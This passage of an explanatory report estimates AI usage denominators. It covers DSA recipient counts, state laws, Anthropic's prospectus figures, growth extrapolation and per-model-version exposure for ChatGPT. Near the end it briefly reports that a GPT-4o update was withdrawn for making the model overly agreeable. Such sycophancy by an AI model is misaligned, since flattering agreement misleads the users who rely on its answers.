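Because the figure is a six-month average, it is already somewhat out of date when published. OpenAI published the average for October 2025 to March 2026 on 27 April, about four months after the middle of that period. When use is growing, the average is also lower than the number for the latest month. If recipients increased steadily between the last two reports, the number for September 2026 alone was about 197 million, or 6% above the published average.

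OpenAI says it calculated the average only to comply with the DSA and that the figure "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes". The figure may still be accurate, but this caveat is a reason not to combine it with OpenAI's weekly user counts, which are counted under a different rule.

A court case about Zalando, an online clothing shop, shows how much the counting rule can matter. Zalando sells its own goods and those of other sellers, but only the part of its business that hosts other sellers is a platform under the DSA. It had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that all 83 million could count, because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen information from other sellers. The provider of an AI assistant might face the same problem if it can't separate its search users from its other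 users.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of its population. OpenAI's October 2025 notice put ChatGPT search above that threshold. The European Commission, which decides whether a service falls into this group, then had to settle whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that this depended on a "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the question when OpenAI published a figure of 159 million.

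On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer prompts with or without searching the web (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). ChatGPT would lose this status if it stayed below 45 million recipients for a full year.

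OpenAI will have to publish its recipient count for each member state. A national count could be a denominator for failures that depend on language or local facts, such as giving wrong voting dates in Slovakia. The yearly independent audits also cover the duty to publish recipient counts, so an outside auditor will have to check whether OpenAI complies.

Researchers could use the designation to ask for better denominators. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request company data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as those to public health or elections. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A researcher studying medical errors could request the number of health questions that ChatGPT answers with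 a web search.

It is less clear whether such requests can cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but argue that the chat function could be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission rejects that argument, the law may give researchers no way to get the usage data needed to calculate rates of harms that build up in ordinary conversation, including most of the harms in OpenAI's mental health figures.

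Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* argues that the Commission's reasoning depends on what a service does, so the same rules could apply to any other assistant that searches the web. If several providers published recipient counts under one definition, their assistants' reach would be much easier to compare than it is with each company's own monthly or weekly figures.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

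The EU AI Act treats reach as a sign of risk, but it doesn't require companies to publish their user numbers. Annex XIII lists criteria that the Commission can use to decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

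Neither criterion is likely to reveal how much people use the best-known models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the Commission can classify most frontier models without counting their users. Even if the Commission announced that a model had passed the threshold of 10,000 business users, outsiders wouldn't know by how much.

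The technical documentation that the Act requires includes details such as the model's design, training data and energy use, but not a count of users or messages. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It also lists the numbers of business users and end users among the sources of systemic risk that companies should consider, and asks companies to describe to the AI Office how a model has been used. The Code doesn't specify a unit or period for measuring the amount of use, so a company could meet that request by describing typical tasks.

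### Incident reports and user thresholds elsewhere

California's SB 243 will produce a public count of failures or near-failures without a matching denominator. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots, which are designed or able to sustain something like a personal relationship, must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. A report of 10,000 referrals would mean one for every ten users at a company with 100,000 users, but one for every thousand at a company with 10 million.

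Judging the safeguard would require the number of conversations in which users showed warning signs, rather than the number of users. A referral usually means that the chatbot detected a warning sign, so a high count could come from good detection or from an unusually distressed group of users. For example, if users showed signs of suicidal thinking in 15,000 conversations and the chatbot made a referral in 10,000 of them, it missed 5,000, but the law would make only the 10,000 public. The law also doesn't specify whether companies should count referrals only for users in California.

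California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly address catastrophic risks from the most capable models. SB 53 requires a company to publish a model's intended uses when it releases the model, but not how much people use it afterwards. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a kind of use that public user counts miss almost entirely. Developers could include the number of agents or runs in the summary, but the law doesn't require it.

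In South Korea and China, further duties depend on a service's user numbers. South Korea uses average daily users in the country over the last three months of the previous year, while China's draft uses either registered or monthly active users. A service with 1.1 million registered users but only 40,000 monthly active users would pass the draft's threshold for registered users but not the one for monthly active users. In both countries, companies have to measure their users to know whether they have passed a threshold, but the rules don't require them to publish the count.

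### What Anthropic's prospectus measures

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its business, which can reveal figures it has not announced before. US rules don't prescribe a measure of AI use, but under guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company that reports a performance measure should define it, explain how it is calculated, and disclose important changes to the method.

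Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The first public version left some customer figures blank, but an amendment on 2 November filled in most of the missing financial information, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic has since completed the share sale, raising $81 billion (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*).

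The main customer measures are based on spending:

| Measure | Value at 30 September 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers that brought in at least $100,000 in 12 months | More than 11,900 | People and programs behind each customer |
| Customers that brought in at least $1 million | More than 1,900 | The same |
| Customers that brought in at least $10 million | About 250 | The same |
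| Net revenue retention | About 900% | New customers, free use and changes in price |

The first three values are in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including customers who have left. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that customers who together spent $100 a year ago would now spend about $900.

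Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that customers pay about 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5, so the same spending buys about 1.67 times as many tasks. For customers who had switched models, estimating the number of tasks from revenue at the old price would give a figure about 40% too low.

The closest thing to a user count for Claude is Sacra's figure of about 40 million smaller customers, who provided 26% of the past year's revenue. Customers who spent more than $100,000 provided the other 74%, or $26.1 billion. These shares imply total revenue of about $35.3 billion, so the smaller customers paid an average of about $229 each, or $19 a month.

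The 40 million figure leaves out people who never paid. It also covers a whole year, so it may include customers who subscribed for a month and then left. It therefore can't be compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and the number of people who use Claude in a week could be well above or below 40 million.

A failure rate per customer would be misleading for most failures because a few customers account for most of the spending. The 11,900 larger customers are about 0.03% of all customers but provide almost three-quarters of the revenue, and presumably a large part of the paid use. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express.

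Office workers who don't write code seem to use much less. Rijo reports that their employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each of them on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. At the example prices used earlier, $75 would buy about 7,100 short replies or fewer than six long coding runs with caching. This suggests that the average office worker isn't a very heavy user, but a few could still account for thousands of agent actions each.

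The prospectus also estimates that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months, so that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint expects these customers to include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. The estimate therefore can't be used as the share of requests that seek help with a crime, because a lab might send millions of harmless questions while an attacker sends only a few harmful ones.

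OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). It has since moved its expected share sale to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders can't see which usage measures it has chosen. If the prospectus reports weekly users, it should show whether the count covers ChatGPT alone or all of OpenAI's products, which the announcement of a billion users left unclear.

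### Voluntary reporting and the case against it

Where the law doesn't require usage figures, each company decides what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, found that no company disclosed significant information about the effects of its main model on society, including the number of users.

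The index's 2025 edition added questions about usage data. Companies' average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and use after release was among the areas where they disclosed the least. Part of the fall may come from the new questions and from newly scored companies, so it doesn't show that each company became more secretive. The index also scores disclosure in general, so a company could get credit for publishing shares of usage without a total.

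*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect information together on how models are built into products and used, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Combining this information would address the main weakness of SB 243. If a company had to report both its crisis referrals and its number of conversations for the same year, anyone could calculate the number of referrals per conversation.

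Privacy is a serious objection to publishing detailed usage data, but a weak one to publishing totals. No one can learn anything about an individual from a worldwide count of 18 billion messages a week. The risk grows when companies divide the total into small groups, since a count of three users in a small town who asked about a rare disease could identify them. OpenAI could protect small groups by adding random noise to message counts, as it already does with the shares in Signals.

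Companies have a better case for protecting trade secrets. A competitor who knew a company's monthly messages and computing costs could estimate its cost per message, and a sudden fall in use could reveal that a product was failing. A count for a single model could also expose a customer that supplied most of its traffic. If a research request would put trade secrets at risk, the DSA lets the company ask for changes to it. Publishing rounded totals a few months late would protect much of this information and still give researchers a usable denominator for past incidents.

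The work needed to report usage depends on the unit. OpenAI already counts consumer messages, so publishing a monthly total should take very little work. Counting medical questions or irreversible agent actions takes more because a person or another model has to classify them. A law could reasonably start by requiring totals that companies already record, and require classified counts only for a few serious harms. For many of those counts, a sample like the one Anthropic took of tool calls would be enough if the company also published the total.

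## Growth rates and bringing an old figure up to date

OpenAI's last public count of ChatGPT messages dates from July 2025, so anyone who needs a denominator for late 2026 has to update it with a growth factor, which is a later figure divided by an earlier one. If the two dates are t years apart, the growth per year is

(later figure / earlier figure)^(1/t)

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025 and, according to The Free Press Journal, 1.2 billion in late September 2026. The number of users grew by a factor of 1.71 in 14 months, or 1.71^(12/14) = 1.6 a year.

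### Growth by unit

The table applies the formula to pairs of figures from earlier sections. For the Gemini app and Google's APIs, the starting figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and the later ones also appear in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

| Measure | Period | From | To | Growth per year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
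| ChatGPT weekly users | Jul 2025–Sep 2026 | 700 million | 1.2 billion | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini app monthly users | Oct 2025–Oct 2026 | 650 million | 1 billion | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Google API tokens a minute | Oct 2025–Oct 2026 | 7 billion | 32 billion | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Google's total tokens a month | May 2025–May 2026 | 480 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT messages a day | Jun 2024–Jun 2025 | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 | 2.4 |

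At these rates, a six-month-old user count is about a fifth too low, and a token count of the same age is less than half the current level. The last row covers an earlier year of faster growth, when ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled, according to Nick Turley's statement in Willison.

Growth depends on the unit, even for a single app. The Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in mid-2025, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI hits ‘code red’ as Google’s Gemini surge reshapes the AI race*, and 950 million in July 2026, 2.1 times as many. Pichai said that its daily users tripled over about the same year. The average monthly user must therefore have opened the app on about 40% more days.

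### Why tokens outgrow users, and what this means for failures

Total tokens equal users times messages per user times tokens per message, so the growth factors of these three quantities also multiply. If a service's users grow 1.6-fold in a year, messages per user 1.25-fold and tokens per message 2.3-fold, then total messages double and total tokens grow 4.6-fold.

Longer reasoning and repeated rereading raise the number of tokens per message. Agents raise it further, and their user numbers are growing faster than those of chat assistants. Google's Antigravity had more than 1.5 million weekly users in early February 2026, according to Pichai, and more than 2.4 million in July, a growth rate of about 2.8 times a year.

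Prices also affect growth. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reports that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT‑5.6 Luna model by 80% in the summer of 2026, so the same budget buys five times as many tokens. But a shortage of computing capacity can hold growth back. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", so some demand may appear in the token count only when new data centres open.

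If the failure rate stays the same, expected failures grow at the same rate as the count of the unit in which they occur. The table shows this for the invented service above, starting from 1,000 failures a year.

| The failure rate is per | Growth of that unit | Failures a year later | Fall in the rate needed to stay at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.6 | 1,600 | 38% |
| Message | 2.0 | 2,000 | 50% |
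| Token | 4.6 | 4,600 | 78% |

For wrong answers, the growth that matters is growth in messages. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test in which responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT‑5.6 Luna than with the older GPT‑5.5 Instant. If the same were true in everyday use, the number of wrong responses would fall unless messages grew more than 2.6-fold. But the test used financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail, so the improvement in ordinary chats could be quite different.

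No company in this report publishes a regular count of agent actions, so any growth rate for them is a guess. Growth in the number of agent users underestimates growth in actions if each user gives agents more work than before, and growth in tokens overestimates it if each action involves rereading more text than before.

### Updating ChatGPT's message count

In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of 25.7 messages per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send 30.8 billion a week, or about 4.4 billion a day. The 1.2 billion may include business accounts, which the 2025 count left out, but these were about 1% of users.

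The number of users is more certain than the number of messages per user. Messages per user may have risen or fallen since 2025, so the table covers a range from a quarter lower to a half higher.

| Messages per user per week | Messages a day | Failures a day at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 (a quarter lower) | 3.3 billion | 33,000 |
| 25.7 (as in July 2025) | 4.4 billion | 44,000 |
| 38.6 (a half higher) | 6.6 billion | 66,000 |

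The average number of messages per user could have fallen because newer users tend to send fewer messages. ChatGPT has gained 500 million weekly users since July 2025, about 42% of the current total. If each new user sends 40% as many messages as an earlier user, and earlier users send as many as before, the average is a quarter lower than it was in July 2025.

The average could be higher because use per person rose a lot in the previous year. Messages grew 5.8-fold while users grew about fourfold, so messages per user rose by roughly 45%, although part of this could come from the change in how OpenAI recorded logged-out users. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 usage study, found that use per person had grown among both early and recent sign-ups. The researchers attribute this to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses. Another rise of roughly 45% would bring the total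 close to the top of the range.

OpenAI also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. It compared each user's messages in their latest 28 days with those in their first 28, using a 0.1% sample of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. The data ended on 31 May, so only accounts created before December could have a full six months of activity.

OpenAI left out banned users, users under 18 and people who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. It doesn't say how it treated people who later stopped using ChatGPT. Suppose 100 people sign up and send 10 messages a week each. Six months later, 40 have left and the other 60 send 15 each. Each remaining user sends 50% more than before, but the group's total has fallen from 1,000 messages a week to 900.

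Even if nobody leaves, the 50% can't be added to the 2025 average, because that average already included many people who had used ChatGPT for more than six months. The average changes with the mix of new and established users. Suppose everyone sends 20 messages a week in their first six months and 30 after that. ChatGPT grew from 400 million to 700 million weekly users between February and July 2025, so about 43% of users were new and the average would have been 25.7, which happens to match the actual figure. Between February and September 2026 it grew from 900 million to 1.2 billion, so only a quarter were new. The average would then be 27.5, only 7% higher, and the total would be about 4.7 billion messages a day.

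In August 2026, OpenAI also removed the limit on text chats for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to "abuse guardrails". Limits remained on file uploads, images and other tools. The change can directly increase messages only among people who used to reach the limit, and OpenAI hasn't published how many did. If, for example, those people sent 20% of all messages and now send 50% more, the total would rise by 10%.

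An earlier expansion of access did increase use. In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used desktop browsing records from US households and found that those already using ChatGPT without an account then had more ChatGPT sessions, relative to households that had used Gemini. This doesn't show how large the effect of the 2026 change was, because that change removed a limit rather than adding a feature.

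Using a growth rate from a different unit or an earlier period can give a very different total. If ChatGPT messages had grown as fast as Google's API tokens, there would now be about 15 billion a day, or 88 per user per week. If they had kept growing 5.8-fold a year, as they did up to June 2025, there would be about 24 billion a day, or nearly 140 per user per week. A small group of heavy users could send that many, but both figures are implausible as averages over 1.2 billion accounts.

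### The comparison with Google

In November 2026, Adam Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was roughly one-fifth of Google's. If Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, ChatGPT would receive about 2.7 billion such queries a day, or 62% of the estimated 4.4 billion daily messages.

Google announced the 5 trillion figure in March 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, and searches have grown since. Infostart's *Szoros a verseny, ott liheg a Google nyakában a ChatGPT* (2026) uses a newer but unofficial figure of 16 billion Google searches a day, which would put ChatGPT at 3.2 billion a day.

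| ChatGPT messages a day | Share that are searches, if there are 2.7 billion | Share, if there are 3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 billion | 83% | 97% |
| 4.4 billion | 62% | 73% |
| 6.6 billion | 41% | 48% |

Most of these shares look high. In the usage study, only 24% of messages in July 2025 sought information, up from 14% a year earlier. Rising by the same 10 points a year, the share would have reached about 37% by November 2026. Fry's count also leaves out much of what people ask. He said that writing and coding help, the main early uses of ChatGPT, aren't things people would search for. Requests to define a term or explain a simple task don't count either, according to UA.News' *ChatGPT web search reaches 20% of Google's volume*.

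ChatGPT may search the web more often than it used to. Fry mentioned health questions, for example, which the usage study classified as practical guidance instead of information seeking. If ChatGPT now looks up most health, finance and shopping questions, well over 37% of messages could trigger a search.

People could also be sending more messages than estimated. If 37% of messages triggered a search, 2.7 billion searches a day would imply 7.4 billion messages, or 43 per user per week. That weekly rate is two-thirds higher than in 2025 and above the top of the range.

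How OpenAI counts searches could also explain part of the gap. Fry said, "Every time you ask a question and go search the web, that's a search" (also quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). This suggests that each question counts once, but ChatGPT can send several queries to the web for one question. If OpenAI counted each query instead, and each question that used search led to two on average, only 31% of messages would involve a search.

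Search Engine Journal points out that Fry didn't say which Google figure he used, or what period and regions the comparison covered. If the ratio came from a few countries where ChatGPT is popular, it couldn't be multiplied by Google's worldwide total. Infostart notes that OpenAI also has a reason to choose a flattering comparison, because it is preparing to sell shares.

The claim still gives a lower limit. If it is correct, uses Google's worldwide total and counts each question once, ChatGPT handles at least 2.7 billion messages a day. The 2.5 billion that OpenAI announced in July 2025 would then be too low, because ChatGPT would be handling more searches than messages.

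Traffic to other websites provides a separate check on the message total. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another website. In the October 2026 Ahrefs data, Google sent websites about 69 times as much traffic as ChatGPT did. Adjusting that ratio for the visit rates suggests that ChatGPT had about 8% as many sessions as Google had queries, or 1.15 billion sessions a day. At three or four messages per session, that would be 3.4 to 4.6 billion messages a day. This range agrees with the estimate, which is encouraging, but the agreement could be a coincidence because the visit rates come from US desktop computers and are more than a year old.

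### Errors in extrapolation

Companies choose when to announce a milestone, and the choice of dates can change the calculated growth rate severalfold. All the pairs of figures below are for ChatGPT's weekly users.

| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million, late Feb 2026 | 1 billion, early Aug 2026 | 1.3 |
| 700 million, end of Jul 2025 | 1.2 billion, late Sep 2026 | 1.6 |
| 500 million, end of Mar 2025 | 800 million, early Oct 2025 | 2.5 |
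| 1 billion, Aug 2026 | 1.2 billion, 60 days later | 3.0 |

Applying the growth factor of 2.5 to the 800 million users of October 2025 would have predicted 2 billion a year later, but the actual figure was 1.2 billion. OpenAI also overestimated its growth. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

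A figure can also be older than its announcement. Fry said in early November that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in "just the last two months", but OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion in late September. Adding 100 million a month from the interview date would give 1.3 billion in early December, when OpenAI was still reporting 1.2 billion.

This problem affects Google's API figures less because Pichai has given one on each quarterly earnings call since October 2025. Each figure was 1.4 to 1.6 times the one before. If that continues, the next would be between 44 and 51 billion tokens a minute. Projecting one quarter ahead is reasonable for such a steady series, but projecting several years ahead would assume that Google can keep adding computers at the same pace.

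Seasonal changes in use can look like growth. *Chat AI* (2024) describes a German academic chat service that had 400 to 500 active users on a typical working day, fewer at weekends and on holidays, and a slight dip when the summer break began. ChatGPT's average of 25.7 messages comes from July, when many students are on holiday, and people under 26 send nearly half of all adult messages. If they send 40% more during term, September's total would be about 20% higher than July's even without any growth. Comparing the same month in two years removes most of this effect, but one-off events can still distort the result. Google Search use, for example, reached a record during the 2026 World Cup, so its growth from summer 2026 to summer 2027 may look slow.

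Changes in definition are harder to notice when the number stays the same. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that a billion people use ChatGPT every week, which Asianet Newsable describes as the first formal confirmation of that figure for ChatGPT itself. Sensor Tower's figure of a billion in May was an estimate of monthly users, and the billion OpenAI reported on 31 July covered all its products over an unstated period. Only the August figure can be compared directly with February's 900 million weekly users.

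News reports can also omit a figure's definition or date. TechRepublic reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of OpenAI's weekly output tokens "across the company". The figure covers only OpenAI's own staff, but a reader could take it to include customers.

In November 2026, NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* (2026) still gave Google's 2025 figure of 5 trillion searches as current. Lists of statistics for 2026 still include ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, also from 2025. Dividing that old message count by a new count of 1.2 billion users gives 14.6 messages per user per week. The mismatch in dates accounts for the entire apparent 43% fall in use per person since July 2025.

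## How much use one model version accumulates

The estimate of 4.4 billion messages a day covers all of ChatGPT, but testers usually measure a failure rate on one model version. A version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Multiplying one version's failure rate by all ChatGPT traffic would include many messages that other models answered.

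### Why a product total covers several models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list different models for different plans and features in October 2026:

| Part of ChatGPT | Models |
|---|---|
| Chat on the Free and Go plans | GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October |
| Chat on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | GPT-6 Sol, from 7 October |
| Chat with the Pro reasoning option | GPT-6 Astra |
| Work and Codex | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, and versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that are separate from those in Chat |
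| Dots (agents that keep working between conversations) | GPT-6 Astra |

Some users can choose their model, but The Decoder reports that people largely ignored the model menu. A version's share of traffic therefore depends mostly on which plans have it as the default.

ChatGPT can also send a message to a model that the user didn't pick. According to 9to5Mac, the defining feature of GPT-5 was automatic routing, with ChatGPT answering quickly or using deeper reasoning depending on the request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and from October 2025 to an updated GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users may therefore have come from a different mix of models than its other replies.

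Usage limits have a similar effect. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that they couldn't select from the menu. A conversation can also pass from one version to another. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT that month, existing conversations continued on newer models, so two versions might have contributed to a harm that built up over weeks.

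The same model name can cover more than one version. In August 2026, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but left the GPT-5.6 Sol in Work and Codex unchanged. It did the same with GPT-6.2 Sol in November, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its intelligence index, but unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) points out that it tested the API version, not the one in Chat. A failure rate measured through the API would also describe only the API version.

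OpenAI also updates models without renaming them. It changed GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, 23 days after making it the default. Some changes affect only the settings. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and restored the old level on 4 February. For failures that depend on how long the model reasons, use during those 25 days should be counted separately, even if the weights stayed the same.

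### Calculating exposure per version

A version's exposure is the traffic on each day multiplied by the version's share of it, summed over the days in service:

exposure = Σ (messages on day t × version's share on day t)

If users send 4.4 billion messages a day and one model version answers 70% of them for 60 days, that version answers about 185 billion messages (4.4 billion × 0.7 × 60). These inputs roughly match GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the default on the Free and Go plans from about 6 August to 8 October 2026, or 63 days.

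The 70% share for free users is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't publish messages by plan. About 8% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying in December, so a 70% share means the average paying user sent nearly five times as many messages as the average free user. If both sent the same number, the free share would be 92%, and free users would have sent 242 billion messages in 60 days. If the average paying user sent ten times as many, the free share would be 52% and the total 138 billion. Luna's share would be somewhat higher in each case, because Go subscribers, who pay, also had Luna as their default.

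Traffic was also growing while Luna was in service. If weekly users rose steadily from 1 billion to 1.2 billion and each sent 25.7 messages a week, traffic averaged about 4.0 billion messages a day, and a 70% share over 63 days would be 178 billion messages. A gradual rollout has little effect on this total if the next version rolls out just as slowly. A version that takes ten days to reach all its users loses about five days of traffic at the start, but regains them while its successor is rolling out.

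### How long versions last

A model is usually the default for much less time than it is in service. The next table gives approximate dates for the default models on ChatGPT's free tier, drawn from OpenAI's release notes, 9to5Mac and three MacRumors articles: *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025); *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025); and *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).

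| Default model | Start | Days until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 82 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 6 Aug 2026 | 63 |

The average is 71 days. The start dates are launch dates, and free users often got a model later than paying users. Even in its 29 days, GPT-5.1 would have answered about 60 billion messages, assuming 800 million weekly users, 25.7 messages each a week and a 70% share of messages.

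After a model stops being the default, paying users can often keep using it for a while. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, paid subscribers kept access to the older model for three months, according to NDTV. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, unwire.hk reports.

Models last longer in the API because developers need time to move their software to a new model. The table uses retirement lists from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and Google (*Gemini deprecations*). For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the start date is the date in the model's name, which can be slightly earlier than the release.

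| Model | Start | Listed API shutdown | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 |
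| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 4 |

GPT-5 was the default model for free ChatGPT users for three months and stayed in ChatGPT for six, but its API life is 16 months. An estimate that stopped when GPT-5 left ChatGPT would omit the last ten months of API traffic.

A model version can stay in use after its shutdown date. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity afterwards, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available in some form after retiring it. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud also set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. Google's own platforms can be inconsistent too. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one Google page gave the model a retirement date of 20 October 2026 while another gave none.

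Providers have the data to calculate exposure per version. Anthropic, for example, lets each API customer download its own usage by model. Outsiders mostly have to guess each version's share, although OpenAI (2026) reported in January, when it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

It isn't clear whether that is a share of all users or only of those who could choose GPT-4o. If GPT-4o received 0.1% of the messages from 900 million weekly users, it answered about 3.3 million a day, or 100 million a month. A failure that occurred once in a million messages would still have happened about 100 times a month.

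The 0.1% may understate some risks. Some subscribers had asked for GPT-4o back because they liked its warmth, so the remaining users may have been unusually attached to it. A study of emotional dependence on GPT-4o would need to count those people directly. The figure also leaves out API use. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

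Use can move to a new model quickly when customers choose to switch. The free model Ox Alpha handled about 15% of OpenRouter's traffic within days of its launch. OpenRouter's customers switch readily, so this is probably close to the fastest that API traffic moves unless an older model's retirement forces customers to switch.

### Testing compared with service

At 4.4 billion messages a day, ChatGPT receives about 51,000 a second, so a test of 100,000 prompts equals about two seconds of traffic. If a failure occurs once in 10 million messages, the test has a 1% chance of including it, while a version with 70% of the traffic would produce about 300 cases a day.

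Testers can partly make up for this by choosing risky prompts. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all 100,000 test prompts contained such signs, there would be as many as in 200 million ordinary messages, or a little over an hour of traffic. But this works only for risks that testers know to look for, and only if their prompts resemble what people in distress write.

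Deployment can reveal problems that testing missed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. Two months earlier, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model overly agreeable.

### When an older version's record counts

A new version has no record in service, so any argument from past use has to rely on its predecessor's. Engineers of safety-critical systems make a similar argument, called "proven in use", when they accept a component partly because it has run for a long time without dangerous failures. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, allows this only if the record belongs to the same configuration, the conditions of use were sufficiently similar, and failures would have been detected and reported.

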